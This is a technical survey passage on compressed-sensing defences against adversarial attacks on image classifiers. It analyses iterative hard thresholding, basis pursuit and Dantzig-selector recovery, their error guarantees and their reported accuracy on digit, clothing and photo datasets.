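These formulas are a special case of IHT, a general algorithm for sparse problems of the form y = Mv. IHT replaces v with v + Mᵀ(y − Mv), which reduces the mismatch with the data, and then zeroes all but the largest entries. Here v consists of x̂ and e, and M is the matrix [F⁻¹ I], whose columns are the cosine patterns and the single pixels. Because the transform preserves length, x̂ and e each cancel out of their own updates, which leaves the two lines above.

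On the row of 16 pixels, with k = t = 1, the algorithm gives these estimates.

| Round | Brightness of the row | Damage at the altered pixel |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1.625 | 11 |
| 2 | 0.9375 | 9.375 |
| 3 | 1.039 | 10.063 |
| 4 | 0.996 | 9.961 |
| True value | 1 | 10 |

The brightness estimate after round 1 is 1.625, the same as plain compression gave. The damage estimate is 11 because the algorithm started from a black picture and so counted the pixel's whole value as damage. Subtracting 11 leaves fifteen ones and a zero, which average 0.9375. From then on, the brightness error is a sixteenth of what it was two rounds earlier, because only the altered pixel carries the old error and it is averaged with fifteen correct pixels. The size of the spike has little effect. If the pixel had risen by 50, the brightness estimate after round 2 would still be 0.9375.

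The value of t matters more. If the attacker also raises a second pixel by 9 and the defender still assumes t = 1, the algorithm removes only the larger spike. The brightness then settles at 1.6, about as far off as plain compression was with one spike.

### Why a few waves cannot pass for a few pixels

The algorithm can go wrong if part of the picture looks like altered pixels or the altered pixels look like part of the picture. An uncertainty principle limits how far this can happen, since a signal made of few frequencies cannot be concentrated on few pixels.

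The proof is short. Suppose every entry of every pattern has absolute value at most √(c/n), where n is the number of pixels. The constant c is 1 for Fourier waves, 2 for cosines along a single row, and 4 for cosines along the rows and columns of a square image. A picture built from k patterns has at each pixel a sum of k products, a coefficient times a pattern entry. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, no pixel can exceed

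√(ck/n) · ‖x̂‖

in absolute value. Squaring this and adding over t pixels shows that those pixels hold at most a share ckt/n of the picture's squared length. With n = 784, k = 4 and c = 2, three pixels hold at most 3% of it. With k = 40, the limit for ten pixels is above 100%, so the principle no longer excludes anything.

Riegler and Bölcskei (2018), in *Uncertainty Relations and Sparse Signal Recovery*, trace the uncertainty relation from work by Donoho and Stark in 1989 to a version by Elad and Bruckstein in 2002 that applies to any two orthonormal bases. If a non-zero signal can be written with p members of one basis or q of the other, then pq is at least 1/μ², where μ is the largest correlation between members of the two bases. Donoho and Stark noticed that such results, which usually show that something is impossible, also make recovery possible, because a picture that is sparse in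 one basis can't be mistaken for a corruption that is sparse in the other.

The restricted isometry property of the joint matrix [F⁻¹ I] follows from the same estimate. Let a be a k-sparse list of coefficients and b a t-sparse list of pixel changes. Then

‖F⁻¹a + b‖² = ‖a‖² + ‖b‖² + 2(F⁻¹a)·b.

If the last term were zero, the matrix would preserve length exactly. Only the t pixels where b is non-zero contribute to it, and on those the picture F⁻¹a has length at most √(ckt/n)‖a‖. The last term is therefore at most 2√(ckt/n)‖a‖‖b‖, which is at most √(ckt/n)(‖a‖² + ‖b‖²). So the matrix has the restricted isometry property for such pairs, with constant

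δ = √(ckt/n).

Dhaliwal and Hambrook obtain the same constant by bounding eigenvalues. Because this matrix is fixed, unlike the random matrices of compressed sensing, one can calculate its constant rather than show that it holds with high probability.

### The error bound

For matrices with this property, Bafna and colleagues could use a 2010 theorem by Baraniuk and colleagues about IHT on signals with structured sparsity. The theorem requires the property to hold with a constant of at most 0.1 for pairs with 3k coefficients and 3t pixels. After T rounds, the error in the combined estimate is then at most 2⁻ᵀ times the length of the true answer, plus four times the length of the part the sparse model leaves out. Here that part is the tail x̂_t(k), the small coefficients of the clean image.

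This already bounds the error in the estimated damage by about four tail lengths. A second use of the uncertainty principle improves the bound for the picture. The true and the estimated damage each involve at most t pixels, so their difference involves at most 2t, and its effect spreads thinly over all the coefficients. The main theorem of Bafna and colleagues states that, after a number of rounds proportional to log(‖x‖ + ‖e‖), each recovered coefficient has an error of at most order

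√(t/n) · ‖x̂_t(k)‖,

and the error of all k together is at most of order √(kt/n) · ‖x̂_t(k)‖. If the clean image is exactly k-sparse, the tail is zero and the recovery is exact in the limit. The size of the perturbation affects only the number of rounds, and that only logarithmically.

The theorem requires kt to be at most a small constant times n. As Dhaliwal and Hambrook point out, the printed statement omits this condition, apparently by accident, though a lemma in the proof includes it.

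There is also a problem with near-ties. The argument shows that the coefficients move very little before the algorithm picks out the k largest. But if the coefficients ranked k and k + 1 are almost equal, one altered pixel can swap them, and the error is then about as large as the coefficient that dropped out. The factor √(kt/n) is therefore safe only when the k largest coefficients stand clear of the rest. A simpler bound by Dhaliwal and Hambrook has no such factor and survives the swap:

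error ≤ τ‖x̂_t(k)‖ + ε,

where ε shrinks towards zero with more rounds and τ is at least √3.

### How small kt has to be

Phrases like "a small constant times n" can hide a great deal, and Dhaliwal and Hambrook worked out the constants. In their theorem, each round multiplies the influence of the starting guess by

ρ = √(27ckt/n),

and the guarantee holds if ρ is below 1, that is, if kt < n/(27c). The value c = 2 fits their own choices of k and t and gives

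kt < n/54.

For an image of 784 pixels, the limit on kt is 14.5. One test used k = 4 and t = 3, which is just within it. Another used small colour photographs enlarged to 125 by 125 pixels, which allows 275 coefficients and one altered pixel in each colour channel. With c = 4, the value for cosines in two dimensions, the limits would be half as large. Bafna and colleagues rely on a constant of 0.1, which is stricter still and, with c = 2, requires kt to be below about n/500.

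Bafna and colleagues kept k = 40 coefficients for MNIST. At that value, the theorem's guarantee does not cover even one altered pixel, and their experiments altered dozens. The guarantee therefore does not apply to any of their results on digits and clothing.

The guarantee is also very weak near the limit. With k = 4, t = 3 and c = 2, the multiplier τ is about 22. Returning a black picture regardless of the input would give an error equal to the length of the head, so the bound is informative only if the tail is less than about 1/22 of the head. Four cosines do not describe a digit nearly that well. The sharper bound, where it applies, lowers the factor from 22 to about 8.

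Dhaliwal and Hambrook also prove a version that holds for kt < n/(8c), which is just enough for 40 coefficients and one altered pixel, but it adds the length of the perturbation to the error bound. In that case the bound is about 21 times the combined length of the tail and the perturbation, which is larger than the distance between the unrepaired image and the clean one.

Some of the limit comes from the problem itself. *Recovery of Sparsely Corrupted Signals* (Studer, Kuppinger and colleagues, 2011) studies the same model, a sparse signal plus a sparse corruption that can be arbitrarily large and can depend on the signal. Its conditions depend on how much is known in advance about the positions of the non-zero entries. The first three rows of this table apply those conditions to Fourier waves and single pixels on an image of 784 pixels. The last row is Dhaliwal and Hambrook's condition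 with c = 1.

| Positions known in advance | Condition | Altered pixels allowed, k = 10 | Altered pixels allowed, k = 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequencies and pixels | kt < n | 78 | 19 |
| Only one of the two | 2kt < n | 39 | 9 |
| Neither (basis pursuit) | k + t < (1 + √n)/2 | 4 | none |
| Neither (IHT) | kt < n/27 | 2 | none |

The condition in the top row cannot be improved, again because of the comb of √n equally spaced spikes, which has 28 spikes when n = 784. Studer and colleagues split it into a picture that is λ times the comb and a corruption that is 1 − λ times the comb. Every λ between 0 and 1 gives the same observation, so even an algorithm given all the positions could not determine how much of the comb belonged to the picture. One of the tests on clothing used k = 35 and 30 altered pixels, both more than 28. At those sizes, no algorithm can succeed on every image and every attack,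 at least in the Fourier basis.

IHT nevertheless performs much better than its guarantee. When Dhaliwal and Hambrook altered up to three random pixels of MNIST images, the average error in the recovered coefficients was 0.19, while the average guaranteed bound was about 10. They suggest that the isometry property may hold for most sparse vectors even when it fails for some.

An example from Riegler and Bölcskei makes this plausible. A signal with m entries consists of r neighbouring frequencies, and r evenly spaced entries are missing. For m = 784, the general condition, r² < m, allows recovery of up to 27 missing entries, while the exact calculation for this arrangement allows half of all entries to be missing. Photographs consist mainly of low frequencies, which lie next to each other, so scattered damage should be much easier to repair than the worst case suggests. Damage concentrated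 in one place should be harder to repair, because a compact blot also consists largely of low frequencies.

### Results on digits and clothing

Since the algorithm returns a picture made of only k cosines, the classifier must be able to classify such pictures. Bafna and colleagues therefore trained their networks on compressed images, keeping 40 of the 784 coefficients for MNIST and 35 for Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing pictures in the same format. Both are about 5% of the total. This training lowered clean accuracy by less than 1 percentage point on MNIST and less than 2.5 on Fashion-MNIST. The networks were small, with two convolutional layers followed by a layer of 128 units and an output layer.

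They used two l0 attacks, each with a randomly chosen wrong label as its target. The Jacobian-based saliency map attack (JSMA) uses the derivatives of the network's outputs to find and change the pixels that most favour the target label, with a fixed limit on how many it can change. Carlini and Wagner's l0 attack looks for the smallest set of pixels it can change to fool the network, so the number varies from image to image.

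| Images and attack | Clean | Attacked | Repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST, JSMA with 30 pixels | 88.5% | 24.8% | 83.1% |
| Fashion-MNIST, Carlini–Wagner l0 | 87.8% | 0% | 85.7% |
| MNIST, Carlini–Wagner l0 | 99.0% | 0% | 72.8% |

The repair undid nearly all the damage on clothing but left a gap of 26 points on digits, although digits are easier to classify. On clothing, the network's average loss fell from 0.140 to 0.040 after the repair, close to the 0.035 for clean images. On digits, it fell only from 0.115 to 0.095, compared with 0.002 for clean images. Bafna and colleagues do not explain the difference. The thin strokes of a digit may resemble altered pixels more than the broad surfaces of a shirt do, which could cause the algorithm to remove parts of the digit or leave parts of the attack.

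The tests favour the defence in two ways. The attacks were non-adaptive, and in the Carlini–Wagner test the algorithm received the exact number of altered pixels in each image, which a real defender would not know.

The tests also lack an obvious comparison, because they report accuracy on clean, attacked and repaired images but not on attacked images that had only been compressed. The argument about one extreme pixel shows that compression can fail, but these attacks stayed within the normal range of brightness, where compression may have removed part of the damage by itself. The table therefore does not show how much of the gain came from estimating the altered pixels.

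Under the JSMA attack on MNIST, accuracy after repair stayed above 75% even with 55 altered pixels. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) treats this figure as a warning sign, because changing 25 pixels can be enough to make people read a digit differently. If a classifier still gives the original label well past that point, the attack was probably weak.

### Recovery and correct classification

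A conference reviewer of Bafna and colleagues' paper objected that the theorem concerns only the distance between the repaired and clean images, not the label. The theorem allows a small error in every coefficient, and other attacks fool networks with small errors spread over a whole image. The reviewer expected that an attacker who knew about the repair could still succeed.

Bafna and colleagues had considered such an attack. They accepted that a few pictures within the error bound of the clean one might fool the network, and proposed starting IHT from random guesses instead of zeros so that an attacker could not predict which picture the repair would produce. They did not use random starts in their experiments. They also thought the attack would be hard to construct because their defence was not differentiable.

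Random starts would probably not help much, because when IHT converges well, its result depends little on where it started. On the row of 16 pixels, a different initial brightness gives almost the same answer after a few rounds, as long as the algorithm still identifies the altered pixel. The reviewer's expectation also proved correct. An adaptive attack in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* fooled the defended network with a median of 14.8 altered pixels, about as few as it takes to fool an undefended network.

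### A patch on a photograph

The last experiment used the toaster patch, a disc that makes a classifier label almost any scene containing it "toaster". In a 224-by-224-pixel photograph, the patch must be about 80 pixels in diameter, so it covers roughly 5,000 pixels, a tenth of the picture. The condition kt < n/54 would then require k to be below 0.2. Large photographs are also less sparse in cosines than small pictures, and a network trained on heavily compressed versions would lose too much accuracy.

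Bafna and colleagues considered dividing a large image into blocks, as JPEG does, and repairing each block separately, but they did not test this. It would work only if the altered pixels were spread fairly evenly over the blocks, which is not true of a patch, since it fills some blocks completely. The guarantee would be very weak in any case, because an 8-by-8-pixel block has n/54 ≈ 1.2, which allows only one coefficient and one altered pixel.

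They instead used the fact that a patch is in one piece. Their variant, Patchwise IHT, tries the possible positions of a contiguous block. At each position it runs the usual algorithm, but treats whatever lies inside the block as the damage, instead of the t largest pixels anywhere. It then chooses the position that leaves the remaining picture, y − e, sparsest in frequency. A sharp-edged, colourful disc takes many cosines to represent, so removing it should simplify the picture more than removing a piece of background would.

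The main purpose is to find the patch, since the part of the image it covers is unlikely to be recoverable. Even if the patch's position were known, the condition 2kt < n from Studer and colleagues would guarantee recovery of at most four Fourier coefficients for a patch of this size.

Bafna and colleagues tested the method on 700 ImageNet photographs with an ordinary ResNet-50 that had never seen compressed images.

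| Share of images | Clean | With patch | Repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct label ranked first | 76.4% | 12.0% | 59.7% |
| Correct label among the top five | 92.3% | 63.9% | 80.4% |
| "Toaster" ranked first | 0% | 85.7% | 4.7% |
| "Toaster" among the top five | 1.0% | 99.0% | 7.4% |

After the repair, the network ranked "toaster" first on only 4.7% of the images, which suggests that the search usually found the patch. Accuracy was still 16.7 points lower than on clean images, so at least 12 of those points must come from other mistakes. In some photographs the patch may have hidden the object, and in others the filled-in area may have misled the network. One reviewer had noticed large artefacts in a repaired example and suspected that an attacker could exploit them.

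This experiment gives the defender more information than the others, because the algorithm assumes that the altered pixels form a single contiguous block. Bafna and colleagues acknowledge that simpler preprocessing might also detect such a conspicuous patch. But their method's only other assumption is that the rest of the photograph is somewhat sparse in frequency, and it doesn't need examples of the patch or retraining of the network.

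## 2019: Extending recovery to perturbations spread over the whole image

Most attacks change every pixel a little, so there is no small set of altered pixels for an algorithm to find and subtract. In 2019, Dhaliwal and Hambrook extended the framework of Bafna and colleagues to such attacks. Their method still trains the network on compressed images, estimates the clean image's DCT coefficients from the attacked image, and classifies the estimate, but it changes how the coefficients are estimated. The conference version, *Compressive Recovery Defense* (Dhaliwal and Hambrook, 2020), uses basis pursuit against l0 and l2 attacks and the Dantzig selector, with an added constraint, against l-infinity attacks.

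### Basis pursuit for a few altered pixels

Against an l0 attack, basis pursuit looks for a list of coefficients z and a list of pixel changes d that together explain the attacked image y:

minimise ‖z‖₁ + ‖d‖₁ subject to ‖F⁻¹z + d − y‖₂ ≤ η.

The tolerance η allows for the tail, the small coefficients of the clean image that a sparse approximation omits. Unlike IHT, this method doesn't require the user to specify how many coefficients or altered pixels to look for, but the user still has to choose η.

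This helps with the row of 16 ones in which an attacker raised one pixel by 10 and another by 9, where IHT with t = 1 gave a brightness of 1.6. Basis pursuit with η = 0 recovers the row and both spikes exactly. The true explanation has a total of 23, with 4 from the constant coefficient and 19 from the spikes. Lowering the brightness by 0.1 would reduce the coefficient by 0.4 but add 0.1 of damage at each of the 16 pixels, increasing the total by 1.2. Raising the brightness would increase the total even more, and so would adding other cosines.

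Dhaliwal and Hambrook's theorem for this case sets η to the length of the tail and requires

√(k + t) · √(c · max(k, t)/n) < 1 − √(ckt/n),

where c is the constant that limits the size of the pattern entries. The error in the k largest coefficients is then at most a multiple of the tail. For 784 pixels, k = 4, t = 3 and c = 2, the multiple comes to about 14, compared with about 22 for IHT. The condition is about as restrictive as the one for IHT, and at k = 40 it rules out even one altered pixel. Where it holds, though, the size of the spikes doesn't enter the bound at all. The guarantees for l2 and l-infinity attacks lack this feature.

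### Basis pursuit for a small change everywhere

Under an l2 budget, Dhaliwal and Hambrook drop the list of pixel changes and let the tolerance absorb the whole perturbation:

minimise ‖z‖₁ subject to ‖F⁻¹z − y‖₂ ≤ η.

The recovery method picks the image whose coefficients have the smallest sum of absolute values among all images within η of the attacked one. By the theorem, the recovered coefficients lie within 6η of the clean coefficients x̂ if x̂ is exactly k-sparse and the perturbation has length at most η.

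In compressed sensing this problem needs an iterative solver. Here the transform is square and preserves length, and a short derivation from the definitions gives the solution directly. The distance between F⁻¹z and y equals the distance between z and ŷ = Fy, the coefficients of the attacked image. The problem is therefore to minimise |z₁| + … + |zₙ| subject to

(z₁ − ŷ₁)² + … + (zₙ − ŷₙ)² ≤ η².

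Think of η² as an allowance. Moving one coefficient towards zero by s lowers the sum of absolute values by s and uses up s² of the allowance. Each further bit of shrinkage uses more of the allowance than the last, so it is always cheapest to shrink whichever coefficient has moved least. The best solution moves every coefficient towards zero by the same amount λ, except for those that reach zero first and stay there. That is soft thresholding. The tolerance sets the threshold through

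min(|ŷ₁|, λ)² + … + min(|ŷₙ|, λ)² = η².

If the whole attacked image has length at most η, the answer is a black picture. Otherwise λ lies between η/√n and η.

So against l2 attacks, basis pursuit shrinks cosine coefficients just as one of the filters in Shaham and colleagues' comparison shrank wavelet coefficients, except that the threshold now depends on the image. Elad (2006), in *Why Simple Shrinkage Is Still Relevant for Redundant Representations?*, explains that when there are more patterns than pixels, as in the l0 problem, shrinkage is only the first iteration of an algorithm for a closely related version of basis pursuit.

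### Four coefficients

A row of four pixels with brightness of about 0.34, 0.49, 0.71 and 0.86 has DCT coefficients (1.2, −0.4, 0, 0), so k = 2. The table shows three perturbations of length 0.2, with the tolerance also set to 0.2. All the lists are DCT coefficients, and the errors are Euclidean distances from the clean row.

| Perturbation | Attacked row | After basis pursuit | Error before | Error after |
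|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.1, −0.1, 0.1, 0.1) | (1.3, −0.5, 0.1, 0.1) | (1.2, −0.4, 0, 0) | 0.2 | 0 |
| (−0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1) | (1.1, −0.3, 0.1, 0.1) | (1.0, −0.2, 0, 0) | 0.2 | 0.28 |
| (−0.14, 0.14, 0, 0) | (1.06, −0.26, 0, 0) | (0.92, −0.12, 0, 0) | 0.2 | 0.4 |

In the first two rows the threshold is 0.1, because each of the four coefficients uses 0.01 of the 0.04 allowance. In both rows, basis pursuit clears the two coefficients that should be zero and shrinks the two real ones by 0.1. In the first row the attacker had made the real coefficients larger, so shrinking them restores the clean values exactly. In the second row the attacker had made them smaller, so shrinking them again doubles their error. The last attacker uses the whole allowance to shrink the two real coefficients, so there is nothing to clear, and the cleaned row ends up twice as far from the original as the attacked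 one.

### Comparing the l2 guarantee with doing nothing

The attacked image is already within η of the clean one, so the theorem allows cleaning to increase the error sixfold. It therefore gives no evidence that cleaning helps.

The factor 6 is also larger than necessary. The clean image and the recovered one both lie within η of y, so they are at most 2η apart. Candes and colleagues use the same step in their proof for compressed sensing, but there it shows only that the two signals would produce nearly the same observations. Since there are fewer observations than unknowns, the signals themselves could still be very different, and the proof needs sparsity to rule that out. When the transform is square and preserves length, similar observations mean similar signals, so this step alone proves a bound of 2η. The last row of the table reaches this bound, so it can't be improved for basis pursuit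 with this tolerance.

The argument for 2η does not depend on sparsity. It holds for any clean image and any method that returns an image within η of y, even a method that picks the least sparse candidate.

Under an l2 budget of η, no algorithm can guarantee an error below η. Suppose two possible clean images are identical except that the first coefficient is 1.0 in one and 1.4 in the other. With a budget of 0.2, an attacker can turn either of them into the image with 1.2. An algorithm that receives this image has to return the same answer in both cases, and any answer is at least 0.2 away from one of the two originals. The same construction works for any η, as long as one of the k coefficients can vary by 2η. Leaving the image alone already guarantees an error of at most η, so doing nothing is optimal in the worst case.

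This also limits how much the theorem can help guarantee correct labels. To conclude from a 6η bound that the network classifies the cleaned image correctly, we would need to know that it correctly classifies every image within 6η of the clean one. But a network that robust would classify the attacked image correctly without any cleaning.

### The Dantzig selector

Candes and Tao (2007), in *The Dantzig selector*, wanted to estimate a sparse list of parameters from noisy data, possibly with far fewer observations than parameters. They also minimise the l1 norm, but they measure the fit differently. Basis pursuit limits the total length of the leftover error, the part of the data that the estimate doesn't explain. The Dantzig selector limits the correlation between this leftover and each individual pattern. In the notation used for images, it solves

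minimise ‖z‖₁ subject to ‖F(y − F⁻¹z)‖∞ ≤ η₂,

where ‖·‖∞ is the largest absolute entry.

Candes and Tao give a reason not to rely only on limiting the leftover pixel by pixel, although that might seem the more natural rule for an l-infinity attack, which limits the change to each pixel. Suppose the leftover consists of exactly one pattern, spread over all n entries with a size of about 1/√n each. An entrywise limit could accept an estimate that misses this pattern completely, because every entry is small. Their Dantzig selector would detect the pattern, because its correlation with the leftover is 1. The Dantzig selector also gives the same estimate if someone rotates the data first, unlike an entrywise limit, which depends on the choice of coordinates.

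For a square orthonormal transform, F(y − F⁻¹z) equals ŷ − z. The constraint then applies to each coefficient separately and requires zᵢ to be within η₂ of ŷᵢ. The allowed zᵢ with the smallest magnitude is the soft-thresholded ŷᵢ, so the Dantzig selector is soft thresholding at the fixed level η₂, as Candes and Tao state. It differs from basis pursuit only in that its threshold does not depend on the image.

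Dhaliwal and Hambrook add the entrywise limit as a second constraint:

minimise ‖z‖₁ subject to ‖F(y − F⁻¹z)‖∞ ≤ η₂ and ‖y − F⁻¹z‖∞ ≤ η₁.

Here η₁ is the attacker's budget per pixel, and η₂ bounds the DCT coefficients of the perturbation. The added constraint keeps every pixel of the recovered image within η₁ of the attacked image. This constraint depends on the choice of coordinates, which is reasonable because the attacker's budget does too. With both constraints, the defender can no longer compute each coefficient from a formula and has to solve a linear program instead.

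The four-pixel row shows the effect of the pixel constraint. Suppose the attacker changes the pixels by +0.1, −0.1, +0.1 and −0.1, so η₁ = 0.1. The largest DCT coefficient of this perturbation is just under 0.185, which is the value of η₂ in this example.

| Version of the row | DCT coefficients | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | (1.2, −0.4, 0, 0) | 0 |
| Attacked | (1.2, −0.323, 0, 0.185) | 0.20 |
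| Soft thresholding at 0.185 | (1.015, −0.138, 0, 0) | 0.32 |
| With the pixel constraint | (1.2, −0.139, 0, 0.108) | 0.28 |

Soft thresholding removes the false fourth coefficient, but it shrinks the other two so much that the third pixel changes by 0.26, which violates the pixel constraint. The best solution that satisfies both constraints changes every pixel by exactly 0.1 and leaves more than half of the false coefficient in place. Its error is smaller than that of soft thresholding but larger than that of the attacked row. This row is a hard case for any sparse method because half of its coefficients are non-zero. In a full image with 5% non-zero coefficients, there would be much more for thresholding to remove.

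### The guarantee for l-infinity attacks

Dhaliwal and Hambrook's theorem again assumes an exactly k-sparse clean image, and requires the perturbation to respect both limits. The recovery error is then at most

6√k · η₂.

Without cleaning, the error is at most √n · η₁, because each of the n pixels is off by at most η₁. Which bound is smaller depends on k and the ratio of η₂ to η₁. The comparison below follows from the definitions.

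Suppose an attacker uses the full budget at every pixel, as the fast gradient sign method does unless it reaches black or white. The perturbation then has length √n · η₁, which the transform spreads over n coefficients. If the spread were perfectly even, each coefficient would have size η₁. The largest coefficient can't be smaller than that, so η₂ is at least η₁. The theorem's bound therefore improves on leaving the image alone only if 6√k is below √n, or k < n/36. For an image of 784 pixels, even the most favourable case, a perfectly even spread, allows only 21 coefficients, about half as many as Bafna and colleagues kept for digits. If the signs of the changes are random, the largest coefficient is typically somewhat over 3η₁, and a safe choice is η₂ = √(2 log n) · η₁, or about 3.65η₁. The bound is then an improvement only for k = 1.

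At the other extreme, the attacker brightens every pixel by η₁, which changes the constant coefficient by √n · η₁, or 28η₁ for this image size. A defender who wants a guarantee against every l-infinity attack has to set η₂ that high. The bound then becomes 6√k times the error of the untouched image, or about 38 times at k = 40.

Plain soft thresholding, without the pixel constraint, has a better guarantee. Where the clean coefficient is zero, the attacked one is at most η₂, so the threshold sets it to zero. Each of the other k coefficients is off by at most η₂ from the attack and another η₂ from the shrinkage. The total error is therefore at most 2√k · η₂, a third of the theorem's bound. With random signs and η₂ = 3.65η₁, this is smaller than √n · η₁ for k up to 14. The argument fails with the pixel constraint, which can leave a coefficient nonzero where the clean one is zero, as the leftover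 0.108 in the example shows.

The constraint alone bounds the recovery error. The clean and recovered images are each within η₁ of the attacked image at every pixel, so they differ from each other by at most 2η₁ at any pixel. Without cleaning, the attacked image differs from the clean one by at most η₁ at any pixel.

The argument with two images also explains the remark by Bafna and colleagues that no algorithm can recover an image well under an l-infinity budget. If two clean images differ only in brightness, by 2η₁ at every pixel, the attacker can turn both into the image halfway between them. Any algorithm is then off by at least √n · η₁ on one of the two. The same argument works if the images differ by any other cosine pattern, and for a pattern that varies in both directions, the unavoidable error is still at least half of √n · η₁. Dhaliwal and Hambrook's theorem doesn't contradict the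 remark, because its bound grows with η₂, which can be as large as √n · η₁.

Dhaliwal and Hambrook also measured recovery errors, but their l-infinity figures are hard to relate to these bounds. They report an error of 213 for MNIST. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, the pixel constraint allows a difference of at most 2 per pixel, or 56 over the whole image. Measuring the error against the k largest coefficients instead of the full image could add at most 28 for the omitted coefficients. The 213 must therefore be on a different scale or a sum over several quantities. The errors for CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, appear to be sums over the three colour channels.

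### Choosing among the programs

A defender using these methods must choose an optimisation problem and its tolerance before knowing which attack produced the image. A mismatch can harm the result. For example, changing one pixel from black to white is a perturbation with an l2 length of 1, and a tolerance large enough to cover it would also allow considerable shrinkage in the rest of the picture.

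Two later papers deal with this choice. *Compressive Sensing Based Adaptive Defence Against Adversarial Images* (2021) selects a recovery algorithm in each iteration based on the leftover error, using a multi-armed bandit method (one that learns by trial which of several options works best). It uses standard basis pursuit for l2 attacks and a version with a different constraint for l0 and l-infinity attacks. Thaker, Giampouras and Vidal (2022), in *Reverse Engineering ℓp attacks*, ask under what conditions one can determine the type of attack from the attacked signal itself.

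### Random noise and chosen noise

The worst-case guarantees for soft thresholding are no better than those for doing nothing. The expectation that it will still work comes from denoising, where the noise is random, as in Donoho's *De-Noising by Soft-Thresholding*.

Suppose a perturbation of length η is spread evenly over all n DCT coefficients, and the defender knows which k of them belong to the picture. Keeping only those k coefficients retains on average k/n of the perturbation's energy (its squared length), so the remaining error has a length of about η√(k/n). With k = 40 and n = 784, 5% of the energy remains, and the error is 23% of its original length. If an attacker puts the whole perturbation into those 40 coefficients, this step removes none of it.

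The next table extends this comparison to the methods that aren't given the positions. It shows the remaining error as a percentage of the perturbation's length, calculated from the definitions for an image of 784 pixels with exactly 40 non-zero coefficients, all large. The middle column is for Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ in each coefficient, and the last is for the worst perturbation of the same length.

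| Procedure | Random noise | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the image alone | 100% | 100% |
| Keep the 40 coefficients, positions known | 23% | 100% |
| Basis pursuit, tolerance equal to the noise length | 49% | 200% |
| Soft thresholding at 3.65σ | 86% | 182% |

Basis pursuit halves the error when the noise is random but can double it when an attacker chooses the noise. With random noise, its threshold comes to about 1.8σ. Soft thresholding at 3.65σ removes nearly all the noise from the coefficients that should be zero, but it reduces the total error much less because it also shrinks each of the 40 nonzero coefficients by 3.65σ. That shrinkage adds about 13 times as much squared error as the noise in those coefficients.

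Candes and Tao were aware of this bias and proposed using the Dantzig selector only to decide which parameters are non-zero, then fitting those parameters again by least squares without shrinking them. For an orthonormal transform, the second step restores the attacked values of the selected coefficients, so the whole procedure amounts to hard thresholding. If the 40 coefficients are well above the threshold, the error under random noise drops from 86% to about 23%, and the worst case drops from 182% to 100%. Under these assumptions, keeping the large coefficients unchanged is better than either l1 method. The advantage is less clear for photographs, because many of their coefficients lie near the threshold. A small perturbation can push such a coefficient across it and make hard thresholding keep or delete the coefficient entirely.

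Candes and Tao's theorem for random noise shows how the error scales. The squared error is at most about 16 · 2 log n · kσ², which is within a constant and a logarithmic factor of what someone who knew the positions would achieve. But for this image size and k = 40, the bound is 11 times the energy of the noise, so it is too loose to be useful here.

If the attacker ignores the cleaning step, the adversarial perturbation follows the network's gradient, so it is neither random nor necessarily the worst possible one. How much of it falls in the coefficients that the picture uses can only be found by measuring. Training on compressed images makes the network rely on those coefficients, which could make the attack concentrate on them. But the network never sees high frequencies during training, so it may also respond to them erratically. The attack could then concentrate on high frequencies instead,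 where thresholding would remove it. The theorems don't show which of these happens, although the accuracy of the defended network depends heavily on it.

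## 2019 to 2021: Reported accuracy gains against l0, l2 and l-infinity attacks

The evidence for these methods therefore comes from classification tests. Dhaliwal and Hambrook's 2019 paper reports the first tests to cover all three kinds of attack. They trained their network on original images and on compressed ones, rebuilt from a few cosines, so that it could classify both. They then computed the attacks against the network alone, cleaned the attacked images and classified the results.

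### Compressive recovery

The next table gives the accuracies on CIFAR-10, which has ten classes. The one-pixel attack searches for a single pixel whose change makes the network misclassify the image. Carlini and Wagner's attacks and DeepFool have no fixed budget and search for the smallest change that causes a misclassification. The basic iterative method (BIM) applies the fast gradient sign method repeatedly and keeps the change to each pixel within an l-infinity budget.

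| Attack on CIFAR-10 | Kind | Attacked | Cleaned |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-pixel | l0 | 0% | 71.8% |
| Carlini–Wagner l0, cleaned with IHT | l0 | 8.7% | 83.0% |
| Carlini–Wagner l0, cleaned with basis pursuit | l0 | 8.7% | 67.0% |
| Carlini–Wagner l2 | l2 | 8.7% | 72.3% |
| DeepFool | l2 | 7.7% | 71.6% |
| BIM | l-infinity | 7.4% | 49.4% |

The attacks pushed accuracy below 10%, the level of random guessing, and cleaning restored most of the lost accuracy except under BIM. A later paper lists the same defence's accuracy on clean images as 84.9%. Under the Carlini–Wagner l0 attack, accuracy with IHT was only about two points lower than that.

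Basis pursuit's accuracy was 16 points lower than IHT's on the same attack, although its error bound was smaller. Shrinkage may be the reason, since it makes patterns fainter than those the network was trained on. IHT also takes the numbers of coefficients and altered pixels as inputs, which gives it an advantage. The 2020 conference version by Dhaliwal and Hambrook apparently has the same figures for Carlini–Wagner l2 and BIM, since the later paper cites it for 72.3% and 49.4%.

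On MNIST, accuracy after cleaning was 92.4% under Carlini–Wagner l2, 74.7% under BIM and 55.9% under Carlini–Wagner l0, compared with 99.2% on clean images. Accuracy after cleaning was again lower under BIM than under the l2 attack. The l0 figure is below the 72.8% that Bafna and colleagues reported for IHT on digits.

### Choosing a recovery method from the image

The later paper, *Compressive Sensing Based Adaptive Defence Against Adversarial Images*, by Gupta, Chattopadhyay and Yadav, proposes an algorithm called CAD that chooses the recovery method separately for each image. ("Adaptive" refers here to the choice of method and has nothing to do with adaptive attacks.)

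CAD has four recovery routines. One is compressive sampling matching pursuit (CoSaMP), a general sparse recovery algorithm that CAD uses when the kind of attack is unclear. The other three are versions of basis pursuit, one for l0 attacks, one for l1 or l2 attacks, and one for l-infinity attacks. In each round, CAD runs a randomly chosen routine, keeps the k largest coefficients, and computes the residual, which is the difference between the attacked image and the reconstruction. It then checks whether the residual fits the kind of attack the routine is meant for. The table gives the settings for MNIST, where k is 80. The tolerances follow from the formulas and parameters in the paper.

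| Routine | Meant for | Tolerance | Condition on the residual |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoSaMP | No attack, or an unknown one | none | Length below 8, largest entry below 1.8 |
| Basis pursuit | l0 | 2.25 | Length above 8, fewer than 15 entries above 0.5 |
| Basis pursuit | l1 or l2 | 0.3 | Length above 8, largest entry between 1.8 and 5 |
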